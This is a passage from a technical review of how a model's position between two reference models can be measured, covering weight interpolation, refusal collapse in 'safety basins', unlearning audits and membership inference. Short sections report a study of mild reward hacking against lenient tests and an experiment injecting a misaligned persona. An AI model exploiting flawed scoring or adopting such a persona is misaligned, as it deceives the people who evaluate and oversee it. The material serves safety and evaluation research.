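Yang and colleagues prove that activations change continuously along the line between the two models, because each layer can magnify a small change in the weights only by a limited factor. But these factors multiply from layer to layer, so the limit for the whole network can be enormous, and activations can still rise very steeply.

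### Evidence for gradual change

The clearest evidence for gradual change comes from writing style. In *Continuous Language Model Interpolation yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2025) used LoRA to train a pair of Llama 2 7B models for each of five attributes, with one model at each extreme, such as formal and informal text. They averaged the weights of each pair in different proportions, had the merged models continue 1,000 story prompts three times each, and scored the results from 0 to 1 with a classifier. Scores rose smoothly for all five attributes. Politeness, formality and simplicity rose in a roughly straight line, while sentiment and humor leveled off near both anchors, as in the last column of the table of blends.

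The researchers also trained models on mixtures of the two datasets. A model that learned a 30/70 mixture perfectly would produce the two styles in about those proportions, which amounts to choosing randomly between the anchors. The merged models' scores differed from those of the mixture-trained models by 0.051 on average, compared with 0.109 for DExperts, which adds the difference between the anchors' logits to the base model's logits. For these styles, then, averaging weights behaved more like random choice than like mixing logits. Humor was an exception, with differences of 0.105 for the merged models and 0.080 for DExperts.

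The scores also stayed predictable past the anchors, to positions of about −1 and 2. Beyond that, the models became much worse at predicting ordinary text, and their style scores changed erratically.

In *Thinking at the Right Size*, Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) measured loss along the line from a base model to versions of it trained to follow instructions or reason. They found no sharp loss barriers for the original models or for smaller copies with about half the layers. Loss did rise toward the post-trained end, but they measured it on the Pile, a collection of general text that suits base models better. Accuracy on generation tasks showed similar trends, but the experiment did not test safety.

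In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) come closer to a safety question by studying a mild form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training is scored. They trained one programming model with tests that accepted slow programs and another with tests that rejected them. Between the two models, failures shifted smoothly from programs that ran out of time or memory to programs that gave wrong answers. The share of hard problems solved stayed nearly flat, even beyond the two models at positions −0.5 and 1.5. Further out, it dropped as the models ran out of tokens before producing a readable program. The pattern held for models with 32 billion and 7 billion weights, though the smaller one could not be extrapolated as far.

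The average stayed flat along the line, but the set of problems the models solved changed a lot. In ten attempts at each position, the models solved 24.4% of the problems at every position, 28.5% at none, and 47.2% at only some. Chance could explain some of this, since one model might solve a hard problem once in ten attempts and the next might never solve it. But the overlap in solved problems fell steadily with distance, from more than 80% between neighboring models to about 55% between those at opposite ends, and chance alone would not produce that decline.

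### Evidence for thresholds and peaks

Lan and colleagues found that reasoning changed much less evenly. As they moved from Instruct to Thinking, accuracy and answer length changed slowly at first, then rose quickly between about 0.6 and 0.7. They repeated the measurements in steps of 0.01, with 20 runs at each step. For the 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model, most of the improvement on the AIME 2024 math competition came between 0.60 and 0.63. Most of the improvement on the harder AIME 2025 came between 0.61 and 0.65. On HMMT 2025, the hardest of the three, significant improvement only began around 0.69.

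Lan and colleagues suggest that merging approximates the intermediate stages of training that would turn the direct model into the Thinking model. This would explain why harder abilities appear later, and why some merged models did better than the Thinking model while giving shorter answers. They acknowledge that the idea has no rigorous mathematical basis and that Qwen's developers did not train the models that way.

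The sharpest changes involve refusal. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) randomly changed the weights of four chat models and gave each altered model 80 harmful requests. Small changes left the models about as safe as before. Once the changes passed a certain size, safety collapsed almost in a single step, while general ability declined gradually. The researchers call the safe region around a model its safety basin. The models still wrote fluently after they had stopped refusing, so the collapse was not simply a result of broken text.

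The VISAGE score summarizes a basin in one number, the average percentage of harmful requests that many altered copies of a model refuse. Models that look equally safe can have different scores. Llama 3 8B scored higher than Llama 2 7B, although it failed to refuse 0.38% of a larger set of 520 harmful requests, compared with 0.19% for Llama 2.

Ordinary fine-tuning can shrink the basin. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also describe the basin's edges as sharp. They fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 random examples from a harmless instruction dataset.

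| Model | VISAGE before | VISAGE after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.5 | 57.0 | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.7 | 52.8 | 3.2% | 9.8% |

In both cases VISAGE fell by about twice as many points as attack success rose, so the models around the fine-tuned one lost more safety than it did. The drop also depended on the choice of examples. VISAGE fell to 48.8 when Bach and colleagues instead picked the examples that would change Qwen's weights most, but only to 65.5 with examples of medium influence.

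A small unevenness of a different kind appears close to the anchors. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) trained 100 image classifiers separately, aligned the neurons of 50 pairs, and averaged each pair's weights. For the widest networks in their main comparison, moving 10% of the way toward the partner raised accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points, but accuracy then fell toward the middle. Moving the same way toward an unaligned partner lowered accuracy slightly, and moving in a random direction made almost no difference. The gain is too small to matter for most safety tests, but it shows that moving slightly toward another model can improve a result even if moving further makes it worse.

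### Why the results differ

Yang and colleagues describe a smooth rise and Lan and colleagues a threshold, though both tested the same pair of Qwen3-4B models. Some of the disagreement comes from how coarse Yang and colleagues' results are. Their averages include easy problems, on which the Instruct model already scored 94.3%, and their detailed results are for positions at least 0.2 apart. That spacing is too wide to distinguish a jump between 0.6 and 0.7 from a gradual rise. Even so, the two sets of results don't match perfectly, since Yang and colleagues saw a larger gain on AIME 2025 between 0.3 and 0.5 than between 0.5 and 0.7. That test has only 30 problems, though, so each is worth 3.3 points.

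Averaging over varied items also smooths the curve. If each item has its own threshold and the thresholds are spread along the line, the average rises gradually even though the result on each item changes suddenly. The results for individual programming problems are consistent with this. If the thresholds are close together, the average jumps. A model may decide whether to refuse in much the same way for every blatantly harmful request, which would put the thresholds close together.

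The scoring method can make a change look even more abrupt. Peng and colleagues had the models always pick the most likely next token, then searched the output for typical refusal phrases. Under those rules, a model whose chance of starting with a refusal falls from 51% to 49% switches from refusing to complying. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis sampled several continuations and used a graded score, so a similar shift would have changed their result only slightly.

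Peng and colleagues also moved in random directions, and over large distances. They varied the weights by up to half their size, and 20 steps across that range would be about 5% apart. The distance between Qwen3-4B Instruct and Thinking is 7.9%, which is fewer than two such steps. The edge of a basin therefore shows how far a model can move in an arbitrary direction before it becomes unsafe. That is closer to a limit on distance from the line between two reference models than to a curve of how behavior changes along it.

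One study measured safety along the line from the Llama 2 7B base model to its chat version and found that safety changed little near the chat model. Its measurements near the base model are less reliable because, when given the chat model's prompt format, the base model often repeated the safety instructions in it, and the keyword search for refusals counted this as a refusal.

Researchers who have both anchors' weights don't have to assume that behavior changes evenly between them. They can merge the anchors at several positions, test the merged models, and use the resulting curve to convert a test result into a position. In the Qwen3-4B results, an accuracy of 85.3% would then convert to a position of 0.5, instead of the 0.70 that even change would imply. The conversion fails where the curve is flat, as with explicit reasoning between 0 and 0.3. It also fails where the curve turns back,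 because the same accuracy, such as 89%, occurs both before and after the peak. An ordinary fine-tuned model also lies off the line between the anchors, so its behavior might not follow the curve.

### Injecting a misaligned persona

The injection experiment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* used persona directions to change an untouched model's activations instead of its weights. At five increasing strengths, the model gave misaligned answers 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% of the time. A copy fine-tuned on bad advice gave them 27.7% of the time. On a scale where the untouched model is 0 and the fine-tuned copy is 1, the five rates correspond to positions of 0, 0.01, 0.20, 0.71 and 1.64.

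At least 98% of the answers were coherent at all five strengths. A random vector of the same size produced no misaligned answers, so the effect depended on the vector's direction. At the highest strength, the injected model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one on seven of eight standard questions. Misalignment clearly rose with strength, but the slope is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 3.98.

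At the next strength up, the measured rate fell. This did not mean that the model had become better behaved. The study counted an answer as misaligned only if a judge gave it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence requirement keeps nonsense from counting as malice, but it makes the measured rate a product of two quantities:

measured rate = share of answers that are coherent × share of coherent answers that are misaligned

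At the higher strength, 87% of the coherent answers were misaligned, compared with about 46% before, but far fewer answers were coherent. The measured rate is the share of answers that are coherent times the share of those that are misaligned, so it would fall below 45.4% if fewer than about 52% of answers were coherent. If only 25% were coherent, the measured rate would be about 22% and the position 0.79, so the model would seem safer than the fine-tuned copy.

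Reporting the two shares separately avoids this mistake. But the 87% describes only the answers that remained coherent, and these may come from prompts on which the model was unusually easy to mislead.

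## Can two models have the same position and still differ?

Two models can share a position and behave very differently, as the two Llama runs at 0.49 on the misalignment axis did. In most safety work, nobody knows exactly what the ideal second anchor would be, so it is hard to say how much such a difference matters. Machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model, is an exception because researchers can build the ideal anchor by training a model without those data.

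### Retain-only references

In an unlearning experiment, researchers divide the training data into a forget set and a retain set. They train the original model on both sets, then use the same recipe to train a second model on the retain set alone. This second model is the retain-only reference, also called the retrained model or the oracle. The researchers apply the unlearning method to the original model and check how close the result comes to the reference. They use the reference mainly to test methods, because developers who trained one for every deletion request would not need unlearning.

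With the original model at 0 and the reference at 1, the position score is

oracle-gap recovery = (unlearned − original) / (retain-only − original)

Vedernikov (2026), in *Not Every Subject Should Stay*, applied this idea to models that judge from video how engaged a person is. Some people's clips have unreliable labels, so leaving those people out of the training data can improve the model. Vedernikov removed the three people whose clips the original model fitted worst. Unlearning recovered 89.3% of the improvement from full retraining on one dataset and 92.5% on another, using about a quarter of the compute.

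These models, then, are at about 0.9 by test results. But Vedernikov had frozen the layers that extract features from the video data and changed only the final layers. The frozen layers' activations are identical to the original model's, so their position is 0. This is not a failure by Vedernikov's standard, because the goal was a better model, but a score of 0.9 could not serve as proof of erasure.

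### The validity-gated audit

In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) make the largest comparison of the two kinds of reading. They studied three models that answer questions about images (LLaVA, BakLLaVA and a Qwen-based version of LLaVA) on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMBench and ScienceQA. In each setting, they used LoRA to train an original model on 1,000 questions and a reference model on 900 of them, leaving out the 100 in the forget set.

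Before unlearning anything, they checked that the scale worked. The original model's accuracy on the forget questions had to be at least 15 percentage points higher than the reference model's, since otherwise there would be little to forget. On the retained questions, the two models' accuracies could differ by at most 3 points. The scoring program had to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the training code had to work as intended.

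Each check revealed problems. MMBench has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, so a random split would put copies of about half the forget questions into the retain set. When the answer options weren't shown, a lenient scoring rule gave one untrained model 87% for the correct letters and 84% for wrong ones. That rule also shrank the gap between the anchors on MMBench from 18 points to 4. Two coding errors removed nearly all the memorization, although training finished without an error message. Qwen on ScienceQA missed the 15-point threshold by one point, which left five settings.

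| Setting | Forget questions, original | Forget questions, reference | Retained questions, original | Retained questions, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, MMBench | 99% | 81% | 95% | 96% |
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 95% | 77% | 92% | 90% |
| BakLLaVA, MMBench | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| BakLLaVA, ScienceQA | 98% | 77% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen, MMBench | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |

Khan and colleagues then applied six unlearning methods at three learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the model. Some methods push the model away from the correct answers or train it on wrong ones, one continues training on the retained questions, and others combine the two approaches. The researchers used three random seeds for LLaVA and BakLLaVA and one for Qwen, which produced 234 unlearned models. They classed 64 of these as collapsed because their accuracy on retained questions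 fell below 70%.

For the other 170, they checked whether unlearning had brought the model closer to the reference than the original model was. They measured closeness in three ways. For test scores, they added the gap in forget accuracy to the gap in retain accuracy. For activations, they took the distance between the two models' average activations in the second-to-last layer on each forget question. They also compared the probabilities the models gave to possible answers.

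| Measure | Closer to the reference than the original | Not closer |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | 132 | 38 |
| Activations | 11 | 159 |
| Answer probabilities | 65 | 105 |

All 159 models in the last column for activations had moved farther from the reference. The median model ended up 13% to 31% farther from it than the original was, depending on the setting, and none of the 11 exceptions came more than 2.2% closer.

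A model can move toward the reference along the line and still end up farther from it, because it also moved sideways. If the original model and the reference are 1 unit apart, a model at position p with off-line distance h is √((1 − p)² + h²) from the reference. At position 0.5, halfway along the line, it is farther from the reference than the original model is whenever h is more than 0.87. Khan and colleagues conclude that unlearning doesn't find the direction that separates the original model from the reference. The distances alone do not establish this, but they do show that the models did not reach the reference.

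Interpreting the size of the distances also requires some caution. Stronger edits tend to increase the activation distance whatever their direction. Each setting had only one reference, a retain-only model trained with the same random seed as the original model. Another retain-only model, trained with a different seed, might also have been farther from that reference than the original model was.

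### Forgetting more than the reference

The references answered 77% to 82% of the forget questions correctly without having trained on them, because some answers can be inferred from the retained data. An unlearned model should therefore reach about that level, not 0%. In the LLaVA setting on MMBench, a forget accuracy of 81% corresponds to a position of 1, and 30% to a position of 3.8. The model at 3.8 is 2.8 gaps away from a model that never saw the questions, while the original model is one gap away, so the model at 3.8 is the worse match even though its lower accuracy can look like more successful unlearning.

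At the highest learning rate, most methods overshot in this way and also damaged the model's accuracy on retained questions. The worst case on MMBench was the method that trains on wrong answers. LLaVA's two accuracies were a combined 1.49 below the reference's 0.81 and 0.96, so they must have added up to 0.28, an average of 14%. This is below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, which suggests that the model had learned to avoid correct answers.

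Overshooting also reversed the ranking of methods. At the lowest learning rate, the LLaVA methods with lower forget accuracy generally had test scores closer to the reference's. At the highest learning rate, the order on MMBench was exactly reversed. Among the 170 models that had not collapsed, those with lower forget accuracy tended to have test scores closer to the reference's but activations farther from the reference's.

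Khan and colleagues also tried membership inference, which tests whether someone can tell that a model was trained on a particular example. The results had no clear relationship with closeness to the reference. On MMBench, the attack separated forget questions from unseen ones better for BakLLaVA's reference model, which never saw the forget questions, than for its original model, which was trained on them (0.19 against 0.01, where 0 is chance). By that measure, the original model would appear to have forgotten the questions better.

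### Forgotten questions in a new order

A model can also have low forget accuracy but still have knowledge that another version of the question brings out. To look for such knowledge, Khan and colleagues changed the order of the answer options and counted the questions that a model got wrong in the original order but right in every other order.

The 234 models showed no sign of hidden knowledge, since they recovered answers about as often as the references did. But LLaVA and BakLLaVA had little deeper knowledge to hide, because they had mostly memorized the exact form of the questions. When the researchers rotated the options, the gap between the original model and the reference shrank from 18–21 points to 5–11.

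The researchers therefore trained LLaVA again with the options in several orders and made 36 more unlearned models, using one random seed. On ScienceQA, these models recovered 25% of the questions they seemed to have forgotten, and the reference recovered 6%. On MMBench, the unlearned models recovered 9% and the reference recovered 7%.

The ScienceQA result is suggestive but rests on few questions. The reference model answered 82 of the 100 forget questions correctly in the original order, so its 6% is one of the remaining 18. Those 18 are also questions that a model without the forgotten data finds hard, whereas an unlearned model may fail on easy questions too. If the unlearned model answers one of those easy questions correctly in a new order, it may be using general ability rather than memory of the forget set. Comparing the models on the same questions would separate the two explanations.

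### Evidence from image classifiers

Studies of image classifiers usually remove a whole category, such as airplanes. A classifier that has never trained on airplanes never answers "airplane", so the reference scores 0% on them and an unlearned model can match it easily. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) examined what these unlearned models still contain. They trained ten references with different random seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and held back another retrained model as a control.

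They compared activations using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two models arrange the same images and gives 1 for a perfect match. They also used a linear probe, freezing the network, training a new final layer on all ten categories, and measuring how often that layer recognized the forgotten category. The table converts their results into positions, with the original model at 0 and the retrained control at 1. The last four rows are unlearning methods.

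| Model | Accuracy on forgotten category | Position | CKA with references | Position | Probe accuracy | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 0 | 0.580 | 0 | 98.2% | 0 |
| Retrained control | 0% | 1 | 0.800 | 1 | 45.1% | 1 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 1 | 0.517 | −0.29 | 46.0% | 0.98 |
| SSD | 0% | 1 | 0.603 | 0.10 | 70.2% | 0.53 |
| POUR-P | 0% | 1 | 0.627 | 0.21 | 83.4% | 0.28 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 1 | 0.087 | −2.24 | 74.7% | 0.44 |

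All four methods match the reference exactly on accuracy, but none gets even a quarter of the way there by CKA. Ordinary variation between training runs doesn't explain the difference, since the similarity between pairs of references ranged from about 0.78 to 0.84. The two internal measures also give different results. SCRUB matches the control almost perfectly on the probe, but its CKA similarity to the references is lower than the original model's.

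These models had mostly moved in the right direction. On images from the forgotten category, the cosine between the average shifts from unlearning and retraining was 0.93 for SCRUB and between 0.77 and 0.88 for the other three. On retained images, it was −0.28 for SCRUB and −0.34 for SSD, compared with 0.54 for the retrained control. Much of the unwanted movement therefore affected images that the methods were supposed to leave alone.

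To test whether these differences mattered in practice, Yong and colleagues retrained the models on just five images from the forgotten category. The references that relearned it needed 44 to 48 passes through the data to recognize at least 90% of new examples. SSD needed 25 to 35 passes. SCRUB needed only 4 or 5, but it lost all its accuracy on the other categories. Amnesiac did not relearn the category at all, although its activations were the least similar to the references'. A low CKA therefore shows that a model differs from the references, but not that it has kept the forgotten knowledge.

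Gao, Unal and colleagues ran similar probes in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026). On CIFAR-10, probe accuracy was 94.0% for the original model and 77.4% for the reference. A model that had unlearned the category by training on random labels gave no correct answers in the ordinary test, but its probe accuracy was still 92.5%, which gives it a position of 0.09.

A high probe accuracy alone does not prove that a memory survived, so comparing it with the reference is essential. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues removed one of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100. The probe then recognized that category more often in the reference (85.2%) than in the original model (75.0%). Features learned from the other categories were enough to identify it.

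References also make the two studies easier to compare. For SCRUB on CIFAR-10, Yong and colleagues measured a probe accuracy of 46.0%, and Gao and colleagues measured 74.8%. Their references differed by even more, and SCRUB's positions are 0.98 and 1.15, so it is close to the reference on this measure in both studies.

Gao and colleagues explain that unlearning often stops the final layer from predicting the forgotten category without erasing the features in earlier layers, so a model's outputs can change while its earlier activations stay the same. When they trained only the final layer, using random labels, accuracy on the forgotten category still fell to 0%. Accuracy on the other categories was 93.4%, slightly better than when they changed the whole network. All activations below the final layer were the same as in the original model.

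The pattern also holds at a larger scale. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, removed 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Every method they tested produced a model more similar, by CKA, to the original than to the retrained one, though a few methods damaged the network so much that it resembled neither. In these studies, matching outputs did not guarantee matching activations, and the mismatch can come from features that survived or from new damage.

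### How much internal differences matter

A model can match the reference in every answer and still differ from it internally. Suppose the final layer adds two activations, which are (3, 1) in one model and (1, 3) in the other. Both models output 4, so nobody could tell them apart by their outputs. A new final layer that subtracts the second activation from the first would give 2 for one model and −2 for the other. Yong and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the final layer ignores some direction in the activations, two models can differ along that direction and give identical outputs.

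The same example supports a reply to the critics of output scores, because a difference that never changes a model's answers doesn't affect people who can only send it prompts. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) makes a related point about deep linear networks, a simplified kind of neural network. A change in one layer can cancel a change in another, so internal activations and overall function can vary separately. Yong and colleagues themselves consider output measures useful when evaluators can't access a model's internals.

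The reference is also only one acceptable solution. Khan and colleagues write that their reference reflects a single training recipe and that other models trained without the forget set might be equally valid. An unlearned model could differ from the reference and still contain nothing from the forgotten data.

The reply is right about what users can observe, as long as the test covers the prompts they might send. Users can reorder the answer options without access to a model's internals, and even that changed the result on ScienceQA. The reply does not help a developer who claims that the information is gone or who releases the weights. Anyone with the weights can train a new final layer or fine-tune the model, which may reveal a hidden difference.

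### Do models joined by a low-loss line work alike?

Similarly, two models may solve a task in different ways even if loss stays low all along the line between them in weight space.

Early research found a link between whether two models are connected and how they generalize. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues summarize two of the results in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025). Juneja and colleagues found in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) that language models without a linear connection generalize by different strategies. Lubana and colleagues found in 2023 that a missing connection indicates that two models rely on different attributes of the input. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) describes one way to compare what models rely on, which is to check which changes to an input leave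 each model's predictions the same. For example, changing the background of an image will affect a classifier that relies on the background but not one that relies on the object's shape.

These results concern models that are not connected, so they do not imply that connected models work alike. Similarly, speakers of different languages use different words, but it doesn't follow that speakers of one language all use the same words.

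*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) includes a more direct test, which Yunis and colleagues first published in 2022. They partly trained a network, made several copies, and continued training each copy with the data in a different order. If they made the copies late enough in training, random averages of the copies' weights had a lower loss than the copies themselves. This was true throughout the region between the copies, not just along the lines joining them.

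But the copies often classified different images correctly. When accuracy on the training data was not perfect, the share of images that every copy classified correctly was well below the copies' average accuracy. Separate groups of copies shared even fewer correct predictions. Yunis and colleagues concluded that the ability to average models is "only loosely related to functional similarity".

Counting only the images that every copy gets right is a strict test, though. Ten models with 90% accuracy and independent errors would all be right on only 35% of images, even though any two would both be right on 81%. The experiments also used small image networks and one regression task, not language models. But the programming models that Zheng and colleagues merged showed a similar pattern. They solved about the same number of hard problems all along the line, but often different ones.

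### What to report with a position

The off-line distance should accompany any position calculated from more than one number, including test results. In the audit's LLaVA setting on ScienceQA, the original model answered 95% of forget questions and 92% of retained ones, and the reference answered 77% and 90%. With the two accuracies as a vector, an unlearned model that scored 77% and 70% would have a position of 1.12, which looks close to ideal. Its off-line distance would be 0.20, or 1.1 times the distance between the anchors, because its retained accuracy is 20 points below the reference's. With 70% retained accuracy, it would still have counted among the audit's 170 models that had not collapsed.

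Two models with the same average score can still differ on individual questions. If each answers 81 of 100 questions correctly, they may have anywhere from 62 to 81 correct answers in common. To detect such differences, researchers can report how often the tested model gives the same answer as the second anchor, preferably on questions that neither has trained on. For comparison, they also need to measure how often two separately trained references agree. In the audit, models with lower forget accuracy agreed with the reference less often on unseen test questions, even when collapsed models were excluded.

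A second kind of measurement is most useful when it could give a different result from the first. For an unlearned model, developers can measure accuracy and also run a linear probe or a short relearning test, with the same test run on the original model and the reference. Averaging differing results into one score would hide the difference, so a report on SCRUB should give all three: 1 by accuracy, 0.98 by probe and −0.29 by CKA.

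## How does the choice of reference models change the result?

Researchers have studied this question most closely in membership inference, which tests whether a model was trained on a particular text or image. In a method called reference-model calibration, they use other models' scores for the item to estimate the score the tested model would have given it without training on it.

### Easy items and seen items

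The simplest test of whether a model trained on an item measures how well the model predicts it. Training on a sentence usually makes it more probable, so a high probability suggests that the model has seen it. But almost any language model gives a cliché a high probability. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) explains that some examples have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them, so using a single threshold misclassifies easy examples as seen.

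Subtracting a reference model's log-probability corrects for this. The numbers below are invented.

| Item | Tested model | Reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliché, not in the training data | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Stranger's address, in the training data | −6 | −11 | 5 |

The tested model assigns a higher probability to the cliché than to the address, but only the address gets a higher probability than the reference model assigns it. Subtraction reverses the order of the two items because each has its own reference value. But with a single test rate per model, replacing the two reference models that anchor the scale would change every model's position without reordering the models, unless it reversed the whole scale.

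*On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (Watson, Guo and colleagues, 2021) found that the correction greatly reduced false positives in several existing tests without making them less accurate. False positives matter because a test that often leads to false accusations against developers is useless as evidence. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) therefore recommends measuring how many seen items a test identifies when it wrongly flags 0.1% or less of unseen ones. At 0.1%, a test based on loss alone identified no seen items.

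Subtraction can also introduce errors. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) shows that subtraction raises the scores of some unseen items with medium or high loss. If an unseen item has a log-probability of −9 in the tested model and −12 in the reference model, the difference is 3, which suggests that the tested model was trained on the item. The raw score of −9 would have correctly suggested that the item was unseen.

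### The likelihood-ratio attack

One reference model can't show how much an item's score varies between training runs. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, uses many reference models to measure that variation:

1. Researchers train some reference models on data that include the item and others on data that do not.
2. For each model, they compute the log-odds of the probability it gives the correct answer. Log-odds approximately follow a bell curve, while raw probabilities do not.
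3. They calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the log-odds in each group.
4. They compute how likely the tested model's score *s* would be under each group's bell curve, and divide one likelihood by the other.

If N stands for the height of the bell curve, the result is

likelihood ratio = N(s; μ_in, σ_in) / N(s; μ_out, σ_out)

A high ratio suggests that the item was in the training data. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), researchers choose the threshold to control the false-positive rate. An "offline" version takes less compute and uses only models trained without the item. It computes z = (s − μ_out) / σ_out and estimates how often an unseen item would score at least that high.

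The spreads can change the conclusion even when the position stays the same. Suppose the models trained without an item have a mean score of 1, those trained with it have a mean of 3, and the tested model scores 2. Its position is 0.5 in both rows below.

| Spread without the item | Spread with the item | Likelihood ratio | More likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.2 | Seen |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | Unseen |

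In the first row, a score of 2 is two standard deviations from the normal score for an unseen item but only one from the normal score for a seen item. In the second row, it is one standard deviation from the unseen score and two from the seen score. With only one reference model at each end, we would get only the position, which is 0.5 in both rows.

Safety researchers could use the same idea. The model in the opening example gave harmful answers to 7% of prompts, compared with 4% for its base model. Suppose researchers fine-tuned ten copies of the base model on harmless data, and the copies gave harmful answers to 4% of prompts on average. The tested model's position would be 0.375 however much the copies varied, but researchers could use that variation to judge whether its training was unusual. If the standard deviation between copies were 0.5 points, 7% would be six standard deviations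 above the average, and the training would clearly be unusual. If it were 3 points, 7% would be only one standard deviation above, so harmless training would often produce a rate that high.

### Base model or trained references

The base model is the most convenient reference because it already exists. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly it can work. The researchers studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token. The teacher sees a reference solution that the student does not. They asked whether the finished student reveals which problems and solutions were used to train it.

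They trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights on 512 math problems, then tested whether those problems could be told apart from 512 it had not trained on. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and they compared its log-probabilities for the tokens with those of a reference. With the base model as the reference, the AUROC was 0.513, barely better than chance. With the average of trained reference models, it was 0.853. The problems, answers and averaging method were the same in both cases.

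The trained references had gone through the same kind of distillation, but on other problems. They play the same role as retain-only references in unlearning. Let g be the change in an item's log-probability that comes from training on other items, and let m be the extra change from training on the item itself. For a seen item,

- tested model − base model = g + m
- tested model − trained reference ≈ m

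For an unseen item, m is zero. Learning to solve math problems changes some answers much more than others, so g varies between items, and an unseen item with a large g can score higher than a seen item with a small g. If g were the same for every item, the base model would work just as well, because adding a constant doesn't change the ranking.

In other settings, g is close to zero. Joseph and Hoshen (2026), in *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models*, fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion and used its original version as the only reference. Fine-tuning barely changed the loss on unseen images but lowered it on the training images. The AUROC was above 0.99 on all three datasets. Whether a base model is a good reference therefore depends on how much the training changes results on unseen items. Researchers can measure this change if they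 have some items they know are unseen.

Lu and colleagues' full method compares each token's log-probability with the highest among eight reference models, since a value above their average could still be within the normal range. It counts positive differences in full and negative ones at 4% of their size. The full method raised the AUROC for the 1.7-billion-weight model to 0.916. Using eight references instead of one raised the AUROC for all 15 models they tested, by 0.15 on average. Four references gave most of that gain for 14 of the models.

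The references' training data also mattered. When Lu and colleagues trained them on a different set of math problems, the average AUROC for the five math models fell from 0.90 to 0.78. The references still learned to solve math problems, but their g matched the tested model's less closely.

Even with good references, a method can perform poorly if it measures the wrong thing. Offline LiRA used the same eight references on the 1.7-billion-weight model but measured the loss on the reference solutions instead of the student's own answers. Its AUROC was only 0.661.

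### When training references is too expensive

Training many copies of a large model is often impractical. Nguyen, Cinà and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference*, train only one reference, using LoRA. They save its weights repeatedly late in training and fit a normal distribution to the saved versions. Each new set of LoRA weights drawn from this distribution gives a "virtual" reference model. The average scores of these models agreed closely with those of separately trained references. How well the spread of their scores agreed depended on a scale factor, so a badly chosen factor would make a score look more or less unusual than it is.

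Instead of using reference models, Rita and colleagues compare the tested model's score on an image with its scores on similar images. The similar images must not be too close to the original, because a model that has memorized the original may also score higher on near-copies. Comparing the images on an early version of the model, saved before it had memorized much, improved the results. Nguyen and colleagues are skeptical of using the tested model as its own reference. They argue that anything calculated from it may already reflect the training that researchers want to detect.

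Another problem is that outsiders usually don't know what data a commercial model was trained on, so they can't build references that match it. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that researchers can check the false-positive rate in a laboratory, where the training set is small and known, but generally not for commercial models. One exception is specially designed random text. For example, a data owner could write 100 random strings, publish one chosen by chance, and keep the other 99 secret. A model that has not trained on the published string has only a 1% chance of giving it the lowest loss of the 100. The secret strings serve as the references, and the comparison is fair because the published one was chosen at random.

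### A twin without the safety data

A base model and its chat version differ in many ways. The chat version has learned a conversation format, a writing style and when to refuse, so a model's position between the two reflects all of these differences together. To isolate one difference, developers can train a matched twin, a second model trained in the same way except for one change.

*Tulu 3* (2024) includes several such comparisons. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a large data mixture, then repeated the training with one part of the mixture left out. The table places the models on a scale where the model trained without safety data is 0 and the model trained on the full mixture is 1. The table also includes Tülu 2, an older model trained on a different mixture, for comparison.

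| Model | Safety score | Position | Grade-school math | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 93.1 | 1 | 76.2 | 72.8 |
| Without safety data | 74.7 | 0 | 76.9 | 71.0 |
| Without math data | 93.5 | 1.02 | 64.1 | 70.6 |
| Without persona data | 93.9 | 1.04 | 76.8 | 53.6 |
| Without WildChat conversations | 95.2 | 1.11 | 75.8 | 70.1 |
| Tülu 2 | 70.7 | −0.22 | 60.4 | 42.3 |

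Leaving out the safety data lowered the safety score by 18.4 points and changed none of the 11 other scores by more than 1.9. The models trained with and without that data therefore differ mostly in safety. The difference between Tülu 2 and the full model also includes large gains in math and following instructions.

The scale measures what the safety data added to the rest of the mixture. A model at 0 is not necessarily unsafe in absolute terms, since the twin still scored 74.7. Developers would still need the base model as an anchor to measure the effect of all the fine-tuning.

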